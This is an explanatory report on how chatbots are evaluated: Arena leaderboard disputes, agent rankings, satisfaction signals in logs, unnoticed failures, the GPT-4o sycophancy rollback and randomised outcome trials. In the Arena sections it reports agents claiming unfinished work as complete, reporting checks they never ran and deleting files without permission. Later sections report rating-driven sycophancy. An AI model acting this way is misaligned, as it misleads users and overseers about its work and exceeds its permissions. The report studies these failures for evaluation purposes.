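Besides benefiting from luck, a company that tries 27 versions and keeps the most popular may end up with one that is especially good at short, appealing replies, and new votes won't correct for this. Arena argues that testing helps companies find their best model and that a real improvement in score has to come from a better model, which is true if "better" means "more popular with Arena's voters".

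Arena and its critics also disagreed about who receives the data. Each battle gives a company questions from real people and a verdict on its model's reply. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and that the critics' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. The two sides differ mostly in how they define "open". In the paper, fully open-source models alone account for 8.9%, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

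Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a judge model, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. It does show that training on Arena data can make a model much better at Arena's kind of question.

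Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from battles, although Arena officially listed only 47. When old models stop competing, the site has to compare them with new ones through a chain of shared opponents, which becomes less reliable if people's questions change in the meantime.

They made five recommendations. The table compares these with LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), which the site updated that May.

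| Recommendation | LMArena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only models available to the public appear on the leaderboard |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Any company can test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | Retirement depends on newer versions, price and score |
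| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | New models and the top ten appear more often |
| List every retired model | A public list from 15 June 2025 |

LMArena therefore adopted the last recommendation but not the first two. It promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena also began marking the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that had competed anonymously before their release. These labels address the effect of luck on a score, which new votes remove, but a company can still choose which of its versions to publish.

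### Arena in late 2026

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. It sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' judgments. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that annualised revenue from these sales reached $100 million in June. This makes the public vote data more important, because outsiders can use them to check the scores, although the sales don't mean that the rankings favour customers.

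Since July 2026, Arena has also published automatic estimates for new models while it waits for votes. A separate Arena study from September found that judge models prefer their own replies 70% more often than people do, which is a reason not to rely on judge models alone.

The biggest change for measuring whole conversations came in June 2026, when Arena launched a ranking for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. People give an agent their own work, such as building a website or analysing a file, and keep talking to it until they finish or give up. There is no second agent to compare it with. Instead, Arena assigns a model at random to each session and looks for signs of success:

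- The user presses a button to approve or disapprove of the result.
- The user's messages contain more praise than complaints.
- The agent carries out the user's corrections.
- The agent recovers from errors when it runs commands.
- The agent doesn't try to use tools that don't exist.

Because the assignment is random, no model gets easier users except by chance. The effect of a model is roughly

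(average result in sessions with the model) − (average result across all models),

with adjustments for how often each model appears and extra weight on recent sessions. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had recorded 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models, and Claude Opus 5 led with an average improvement of 12.19%.

Unlike a vote, this method follows one person's task from start to finish, and the user's follow-up messages respond to one agent only. But it has to infer success from what users do, and Arena has already changed some of its rules for inferring it. Its original measure of how well agents respond to correction counted only turns in which the user had corrected something. If two agents each took 100 turns, one that made ten mistakes and fixed nine after the user complained would score 90%, while one that made two mistakes and fixed one would score only 50%, despite making fewer mistakes.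 On 30 September 2026, Arena started counting every turn it could judge, so that an agent also gets credit for being right the first time.

A user's approval also doesn't measure helpfulness when the agent has misled the user. Arena found that agents sometimes leave one part of a multi-part request unfinished and present the work as complete. A user who believes the agent may press the approve button and say thank you.

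On 8 October, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents act without permission, attribute things falsely, or claim to have finished when they haven't. It covers 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they hadn't run. Few users think to ask an agent not to do these things, so an evaluator who scores only the stated request would miss these failures.

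## Reading satisfaction from the records of real conversations

Arena's agent ranking infers success from what people do while they work. A company can do the same with the records of any chatbot it runs, without asking its users anything. The records cover real needs and far more conversations than a survey could. But nobody wrote down what the users wanted, so the evaluator has to guess from their behaviour whether they got it.

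### Signals with two readings

Every common signal fits both a user the chatbot helped and a user it didn't:

| What the user does | If the chatbot helped | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a thumbs up | The answer worked | The answer was flattering, and she hasn't tried it yet |
| Gives a thumbs down | The answer was right but unwelcome | The answer was wrong |
| Says thanks | She has what she needs | She is being polite before looking elsewhere |
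| Rephrases the request | The first answer showed her what she really wanted | The chatbot misunderstood her |
| Corrects the chatbot | The draft was good enough to be worth fixing | She is doing the chatbot's work for it |
| Leaves | She has solved the problem | She has given up |
| Copies the text | She is using it | She is pasting it into a search engine to check it |
| Comes back the next day | She trusts it | Yesterday's answer failed |

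The messages before a user leaves often help show whether the problem was solved. Someone who leaves after writing "perfect, that runs now" has probably solved it, while someone who leaves after asking the same question three times probably hasn't. The text of a conversation doesn't show whether the user copied a response, so only a company that logs copying can use it as a signal.

A long conversation is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested counting long conversations as successes. Replies chosen to draw another message from the user were controversial most often, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking. When the researchers looked for signs of joy as well as length, 8.5% of replies were controversial, half the original chatbot's 17%.

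### Turning messages into labels

To count these signals in thousands of conversations, an evaluator can:

1. Define each signal, with examples and a rule for messages that fit two definitions.
2. Have a judge model label every user message after the first.
3. Have people label a sample independently, and compare their labels with the model's.
4. Compare groups, such as users whom the company randomly assigned to the old or new version of a chatbot.

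In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) carried out the first three steps on conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from Chatbot Arena's site. They used one label for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing a request, saying the reply is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. For example, asking the chatbot to label the y-axis of a chart it has just drawn counts as negative feedback because the first chart was incomplete.

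The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, and two of them labelled about half of these separately. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of labels that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. Kappa was 0.74 for sorting messages into praise, negative feedback and neither, and 0.60 with all the labels. Even careful readers therefore disagree fairly often about what kind of complaint a message contains.

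GPT-4o-mini did much worse. It found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. For every 100 messages with feedback, it would flag about 36 of them and 23 others, so a company that relied on the number of flagged messages would report 59 instead of 100. The model's published accuracy was 41.6% at separating feedback from no feedback but 55.4% when it also had to separate praise from complaints, which is odd because the second task ought to be harder.

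A newer judge would probably do better, but its errors would still matter in the fourth step. If the judge misses sarcasm and the new version of a chatbot draws more sarcasm from users, the new version will look better than it is.

### How often users react

Estimates of how often people give feedback vary widely, even for the same collection. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%) contained feedback. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat and found negative feedback in 17% of follow-ups and no feedback in about 82%. To prepare their simulators that report satisfaction, Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 messages. The model labelled 14.2% as criticism and 1.3% as praise.

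The hand-labelled sample has only 34 conversations and uses a broad definition of negative feedback. Most of the neutral messages in *WildReward* were new requests unrelated to the previous reply, which provide very little evidence of whether that reply helped.

According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), positive follow-ups from ChatGPT users were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, whereas criticism outnumbered praise by 11 to 1 in the Gemini labels. These ratios can't be compared because the models, the users and the classifiers all differ. To track a rate over time, an evaluator must keep the definitions and the judge the same.

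Some feedback also praises bad replies or criticizes good ones. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praise a chatbot for answering a harmful request it should have refused, and *WildReward* includes complaints about refusals that were correct. But refusals made up less than 3% of the replies in the first study, so they can't explain most complaints.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints were useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite WildChat replies that had drawn complaints, showing it each complaint, and trained the small model Vicuna-7B on the results. Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose from 6.09 to 6.86, but its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 23.4. Training on new answers to randomly chosen requests, without any feedback, gave scores of 6.19 and 28.7. Using the complaints therefore helped on MT-Bench's short questions but hurt on WildBench's longer, more detailed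 ones.

### Learning the signals from ratings

Microsoft takes a different approach with Copilot, its general-purpose chatbot. Instead of defining the signals in advance, it has a language model learn them from conversations that users have rated. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, call the method SPUR. It has three steps:

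1. GPT-4 reads conversations with a thumbs up or down and gives up to three reasons for each, based on how the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. It condenses the reasons, one batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, it decides which signs are present and rates how strongly each one affects the user's satisfaction, from 1 to 10. Absent signs get zero.

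The overall score is

*R* = Σ *s*ᵢ − Σ *d*ⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are the ratings for satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Suppose a user rephrases a question (7), then thanks the chatbot (6) and asks a curious follow-up (3). The score is 6 + 3 − 7 = 2, and the evaluator can see exactly where it came from.

After learning from about 400 rated conversations, SPUR predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on other Copilot conversations with an F1 score of 75.4. GPT-4 without the learned rubric scored 68.3, and a simple statistical model based on numerical representations of the text scored 73.3. SPUR beat the statistical model by only 2.1 points, so its main advantage over that model is that people can read its reasons.

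The learned signs don't transfer well. Lin and colleagues also tried SPUR on three collections of conversations about tasks such as making bookings. Learning a new rubric for each collection raised the F1 score by an average of 13% over reusing Copilot's rubric. Inaccurate information caused much of the dissatisfaction with Copilot, while users of the booking chatbot were more often unhappy about having to search for themselves or settle for a second choice.

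SPUR also has trouble with users who are neither pleased nor annoyed. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) retested it on the same three collections with a neutral label added, and nine of SPUR's twelve published scores were below 50. SPUR wasn't designed for three labels, so the researchers had to treat scores near zero as neutral. SPUR remains a standard comparison, and *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a version of it.

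A deeper limitation is that SPUR learns from people who chose to give a thumbs up or down. Most evaluators will have ratings for only a small share of conversations, and that share can be misleading. Suppose 9,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied users and 1% of the others rate it, it gets 270 thumbs up and 10 down, or 96% positive. If the rates are instead 1% and 5%, the same chatbot gets 90 up and 50 down, or 64% positive.

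When Microsoft ran classifiers for gratitude and complaints on a week of Copilot conversations, users' messages leaned more negative than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company that counts only the ratings may therefore miss many complaints.

### Estimating completion without labels

Many companies have conversations but no ratings. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra and colleagues, November 2025) presents a method for this situation. The method assumes that each conversation has one goal and that most users achieve it.

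A language model first summarises what the user wants from each conversation. An algorithm then sorts the summaries into more groups than are likely to be needed, and the language model names the groups and merges those that overlap. The groups were stable across repeated runs for most of the collections tested, but not for coding or insurance, where conversations could reasonably be sorted in several ways.

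The researchers estimate whether a user finished by training a small model on conversations with a marker after the last reply. They then give the model a new conversation without the marker, and it predicts what comes next. If it predicts the marker, the conversation counts as complete. If it predicts more turns instead, those turns suggest what remained to be done.

To check the estimates on ordinary chats, they labelled 100 LMSYS conversations by hand. An 8-billion-parameter model with no extra training for this collection was right about 74% of the time, compared with about 43% for a 70-billion-parameter judge. But the published figures imply that about 69 of the 100 conversations were complete, so calling every conversation complete would have been right about 69% of the time, with the same F1 score as the 8-billion-parameter model (0.82).

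For the other collections, they cut some conversations short at random and tested whether the model could tell:

| Conversations | Small trained model | 70-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Databases, computer commands and factual lookups | 98% | 97% |
| Online shopping | 92% | 92% |
| Insurance | 91% | 95% |
| Coding | 47% | 53% |

The small model matched or slightly beat the much larger judge on the first two collections and came within four points of it on insurance. This is useful because a small model takes little compute to run on every conversation. Coding was hard because users often got their answer in the first turn and then asked follow-up questions, so the conversations had no natural end. Soroka and colleagues also measured how many different replies the model might have given, as a sign of uncertainty, but they had no labels to check this against.

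A conversation that stops halfway through a purchase is much easier to spot than one that seems complete but has the wrong result. The packing conversation would probably count as complete, because the woman got her one-page list and had no obvious next step.

### Failures the user never discovers

Suppose a man who has just lost his job asks a chatbot to improve his CV. He qualifies for a retraining grant if he applies within 30 days, but the chatbot doesn't mention it. He likes the CV, gives it a thumbs up, says thanks and returns a week later for help with a covering letter. The deadline passes and he never hears of the grant.

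Every signal in his record is positive. Now suppose a second chatbot tells him about the grant but links to an old form. He discovers the mistake, comes back to complain, gets the right form and applies in time. The second chatbot has helped him far more, but its record contains a correction and perhaps a thumbs down. That partial failure is recorded because he noticed it, but when a chatbot misses an unstated need completely, the user doesn't find out and the record contains no evidence of the failure.

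In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often chatbots fail without the user complaining. Language models tagged 100,000 English WildChat conversations with signals such as user frustration, and Claude Opus 4.6 used the tags to classify whether each conversation had failed. It labeled 63% of them as failures, and in 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

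In the most common pattern, the user left with the goal unresolved. In the second most common, the chatbot answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and in the third, it made a confident mistake that the user accepted. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same categories, points out that such a mistake can look like a success because the chatbot sounds authoritative and the user seems satisfied.

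The 79% needs careful interpretation because in 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message and so couldn't complain in a later one. The 79% drops to 50% when only conversations with several turns are counted. Two models agreed on 94% of the final labels when both worked from the same summary of tags, but agreement fell to 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Potts and Sudhof read transcripts by hand to develop their categories, but these agreement figures don't compare the models with people.

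They also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that is almost guaranteed when there is no later user message.

The tags are more informative about unstated needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without seeking clarification in 21.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% for the original replies, and it less often made assumptions without saying so. But it gave people more than they needed in 27.9% of cases, compared with 17.2% for the original replies.

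Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. An evaluator who compares complaint rates across subjects may therefore conclude that a chatbot is worst at software development, when users may just be better able to notice its mistakes there.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic, meaning too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed.

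OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

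Before release, the company checked the update in several ways:

- Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy.
- In a small trial with real users, people seemed to like the new model. These trials look at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't something they had been told to look for.

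OpenAI gave the numbers more weight and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began fully withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about a day.

The trial couldn't provide an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. If people give a thumbs up to responses that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings will agree more and then do well in a trial that counts the same kind of ratings. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

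In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials look good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target because people may come to regret advice they liked at first, but it wouldn't help the man who never hears of the grant, since he doesn't know he missed it.

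### When approval and benefit diverge

Later evidence from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggests the problem isn't confined to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to let Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

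The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't only reflect users rating more generously in areas such as relationships.

In conversations with signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on whether users had noticed the harm. When users had followed Claude's advice and acted against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, ratings were well below average, and many of these users said they regretted it. When users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average, and most of these users still held those beliefs.

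Agreeable replies may not have caused the high ratings, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer. Using it to select replies didn't substantially change the share that encouraged this kind of dependence, so a bias in raw ratings may not carry over fully into training.

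Privacy limits what such studies can learn. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that summarises groups of conversations, so that researchers don't have to read individual ones, and Microsoft removed personal details from its Copilot data. These protections are important because people discuss their health, money and relationships with chatbots, but they make it hard to link one user's conversations. If the man with the CV learned about the grant a month later and complained in a new chat, an evaluator who saw each conversation separately would still count the first one as a success.

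## Testing whether people achieve more with the chatbot

The man's thumbs up doesn't show whether he got the retraining grant, but the grant office has a record of it. An outcome study relies on facts like this. The evaluator:

1. chooses a task whose result someone can check without asking for the user's opinion, such as a diagnosis, an exam or a grant application
2. recruits people who might use a chatbot for it, and assigns each of them at random to the chatbot, a different chatbot or their usual means, such as a search engine
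3. leaves them to do the task in their own way
4. compares the groups' results, the time they took and, where it matters, what they can do later without help.

Since chance decides who gets the chatbot, the groups should otherwise be alike, and the estimated effect of the chatbot is

(average result with the chatbot) − (average result with the usual means).

Suppose 1,000 people who have just lost their jobs all qualify for the grant. Half get the chatbot and half look for help as they usually would. Six weeks later, 90 of the 500 chatbot users have applied for the grant, compared with 140 of the others. The chatbot has lowered the application rate from 28% to 18%, perhaps because the job centre's website mentions the grant and the chatbot doesn't. This effect is measurable even if no conversation mentioned the grant.

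The evaluator still has to choose the right outcome to measure. A study that compared only the quality of the CVs would miss the grant. Income after six months would reflect the grant and any help with needs that nobody had thought of, but it varies so much for other reasons that the study would need far more people.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

The best-known study of this kind, by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what the problem might be and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The ten scenarios included a headache after a night of drinking, an exhausted new mother and the symptoms of gallstones, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*.

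Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models found the right condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, while people using the same models found it in fewer than 34.5%. According to Tuoi Tre News' *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice*, the models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in under 44.2%.

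People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. They seem to have done worse at identifying conditions, since Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines made the correct diagnosis over 40% of the time.

The comparison with the control group shows that these chatbots didn't help, and the comparison with the models alone helps explain why. For conditions, people using the chatbots scored about 60 points lower than the models did on their own, so most of the problem lay in the conversation. For the course of action, people scored only about 12 points lower, but the models themselves were wrong more than 40% of the time, so better conversations alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

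In the transcripts, people left out symptoms that would have changed the answer, and when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, they didn't always include it in their own answer. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results poorly predicted where people would fail.

The omitted symptoms are an awkward kind of unstated need. Participants who don't know that a symptom on their sheet matters have no reason to type it, though a doctor would ask about it.

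### The same questions with and without a person

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured the same gap with exam questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 50 times on each. For the main study, they recruited 650 people through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with one of the two chatbots. They paid each person $5 plus ten cents per correct answer.

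When the models had to answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, their accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people using them. Letting the models answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. Even then, a model's accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how well people did on it with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if chance variation were the only reason the two differed.

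The difference between the two models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Someone deciding whether to pay for the larger model would probably want the smaller figures.

To see where the errors came from, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model always got right alone but that a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o classified the conversations:

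| What the chatbot told the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, which the user didn't submit | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

So most of these failures happened because the person never received a good answer, not because they overruled one. Often this was because they had asked a related but vaguer question, such as a maths problem with a number missing. A chatbot that noticed the gap and asked for the number could have prevented some of these failures.

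Only 34% of conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user restating the question almost exactly, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. Laban and colleagues cite this 34% as the share of people who passed on all the information, but it would exclude anyone who passed on everything and then disagreed with the model.

Unlike the Oxford study, ChatBench found that chatbots helped. People who first tried a question alone and then used the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who got half the answers right alone would get about 72% right with the chatbot. But ChatBench compared the chatbot with no help at all, while the Oxford study's control group could search the internet, so it was easier for ChatBench to find a benefit. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot is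 worth offering should compare it with what people would otherwise use.

### Newer models and better results

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are all 2024 models, so the Oxford figures are weak evidence of how people would do with a current chatbot. Hua and colleagues' own experiment, from July 2026, gives some idea of what has changed. They wrote four cases in which a patient's first message sounds harmless and the danger emerges later, and tested them on models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. No real patients took part, and the messages came from a script or, in some runs, a simulated patient.

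In one case, the patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. The patient later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. All three models replied to the first message with advice for managing at home, and none asked about long-term illness or medication. Across the four cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

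The models did much better once the patient had revealed the danger. When a patient stated an unsafe plan, such as sleeping it off, they corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. They were still weak at drawing out information the patient hadn't offered. A short instruction to ask questions first stopped them from giving advice too early, but even then only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. These counts are rough because each case was run only once, and they can't show how many real patients would have been harmed. They do suggest that newer models still have part of the problem found in the Oxford study.

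Trials with better results have mostly used a different task or different users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomised 68 students, and those with a language model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students know which findings to type in and can judge the answers. Much of the gap also came from one case, a blood vessel disease that 85.3% of the students with a model and none of the control group recognised.

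In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients who were about to see a specialist at one of two hospitals in western China, then wrote a report for the doctor. The trial analysed data from 2,069 people. Most were patients with their own complaints, and the rest were accompanying a patient. A third used PreA alone, a third used it with help from staff and a third didn't use it.

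Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for people who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for the control group, a reduction of 28.7%. The reduction was about 24% after including the time doctors spent reading the reports. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up, though waits at these hospitals already averaged over half an hour. They also rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44).

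Doctors rated the PreA reports 3.69 out of 5 for usefulness and the control reports 1.73, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any notes would have scored higher. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. A review, *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, points out that the PreA reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the trial can't isolate the value of the questions. None of the trial's main outcomes measured patients' health.

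PreA ran on a small, older OpenAI model, so its success doesn't depend on recent progress. It more likely succeeded because the chatbot asked the questions and a doctor made the decisions, whereas participants in the Oxford study had to do both themselves.

A study without a comparison group can't show whether people achieve more with a chatbot. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, October 2026) reported that the doctors watching each conversation never had to stop one for preset safety reasons. That is evidence about safety, but it doesn't show whether the patients fared better than they would have without the chatbot.

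### Comparing two chatbots on open-ended work

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared a retrained model with the original model and with the original instructed to ask questions, so the study had no group without a chatbot. Participants worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement for at least eight turns. They rated the interaction every three turns and the finished document at the end.

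| | Original model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document good | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

CollabLLM's users also took 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the one with the instruction. The eight-turn minimum makes these time savings harder to interpret, because users couldn't stop before then even if they already had a perfect draft.

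Between the sixth and ninth turns, the ratings fell for the original model and rose for the other two, which a test of the first reply alone couldn't have detected. One participant liked being made to think of "things you never thought of", but another complained about having to repeat information.

A blog post can't be checked against a correct answer the way a diagnosis can, so the people who wrote the documents also graded them. This makes the study weaker evidence about unstated needs than the medical trials. Someone applying for a course may be happy with a personal statement that leaves out something the admissions office looks for. Having admissions staff grade the statements, without knowing which assistant had helped, would address this problem.

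CollabLLM's training relied on a role-playing simulator, but Suh and colleagues got no detectable gain from the same kind of simulator. Their result is a reason not to assume that CollabLLM's gain would carry over to other models, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two projects started from different models and rewarded different things.

### What people can do afterwards

A student who asks a chatbot for the answer to a homework question usually also needs to pass the exam, but rarely says so. Measuring only homework scores can make a chatbot look helpful when it lowers exam scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school maths students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without the tutor, by 17%.

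This doesn't always happen. In another trial from the same review, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person to roughly the 84th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that dental students who trained for a week with videos and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unassisted skills test than students who had only the videos.

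Random assignment is very important when testing whether a chatbot helps people achieve more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But participants chose whether to ask, and people who find the puzzles hard may be more likely to want help, so the AI may not have caused the difference.

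For some conversations, it isn't clear which outcome would show that the chatbot helped. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a ten-day trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in a journal. The chatbot users ended up less committed to their career plans. The chatbot may have unsettled them or helped them see problems with a bad plan. An evaluator has to decide before the study which result would count as help, and in this case might have to wait a few years to find out whether the users were better off.

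### When an outcome study is worth the money

The number of people needed grows quickly as the expected effect gets smaller. A common rule of thumb for comparing two success rates is

people per group ≈ 16 · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the typical success rate and *d* is the smallest difference the study should be able to detect. With *p* at 50%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 400 people per group, and a 5-point difference takes 1,600. Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation, and the conversations averaged 28 minutes. At that price, two groups cost about $8,000 in the first case and $32,000 in the second, before anyone has written the scenarios or checked the results.

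Most studies also assign the task. Participants may be asked about a headache they don't have, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently with questions they care about. But assigned tasks let the evaluator include a need that the participant doesn't know about. A doctor who writes a scenario knows which symptom is decisive, and someone who knows the customs rules could write a similar scenario for the packing case. When people bring their own tasks, as in PreA, the needs are real, but nobody knows the right answers in advance.

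Slow outcomes bring further problems. People drop out or stop using the chatbot, and comparing only those who kept going would make it look more helpful than it is. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for students, therefore kept everyone in the analysis however little they used the app. It found an improvement in positive feelings but not in negative ones. Some people in the control group may start using a chatbot on their own. The company may also update its model halfway through, which is a reason to test a fixed, dated version, though that version may no longer be available when the results appear.

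It makes little sense to run an outcome study for every release. For tasks like rewriting an email, users can usually judge the result themselves, and votes or simulated users are much cheaper. Outcome studies are most worthwhile when mistakes are serious and users can't recognise them, as with medical, legal or benefits advice, and when the decision is whether to offer a chatbot at all. Arenas and benchmarks compare chatbots only with one another, so they can't show whether people would be better off with a search engine.

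Even after the tested model is retired, an evaluator can give the same scenarios to new participants with a newer chatbot, or use the old conversations to improve a cheaper test, such as one with simulated users. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on conversations from their study, its success rates with GPT-4o on new questions correlated with people's at 0.63, up from 0.41 before training.

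## Calculating and checking the final score

Most of these tests produce hundreds of verdicts, which the evaluator must reduce to a few figures. In an example with invented figures, 200 conversations each contain three moments at which a good reply would meet an unstated need. Chatbots A and B both reply at all 600 moments, and a judge model passes 40% of A's replies and 45% of B's. B scores higher, but closer analysis may not confirm that it is better.

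### Three verdicts on one conversation

The 600 verdicts on A aren't 600 independent pieces of evidence, because a chatbot that misreads a user at one moment will probably misread her at the next. If each conversation has *m* verdicts, and verdicts in the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the pass rate is larger by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ.

With three verdicts and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so the 600 verdicts carry as much information as 600 / 1.6 = 375 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for A is 1.96 · √(0.4 · 0.6 / 375), or about 5 points. An evaluator who ignored the grouping would report about 4 points.

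The evaluator doesn't have to guess the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which come straight from the data. In a slightly rearranged form, the formula is

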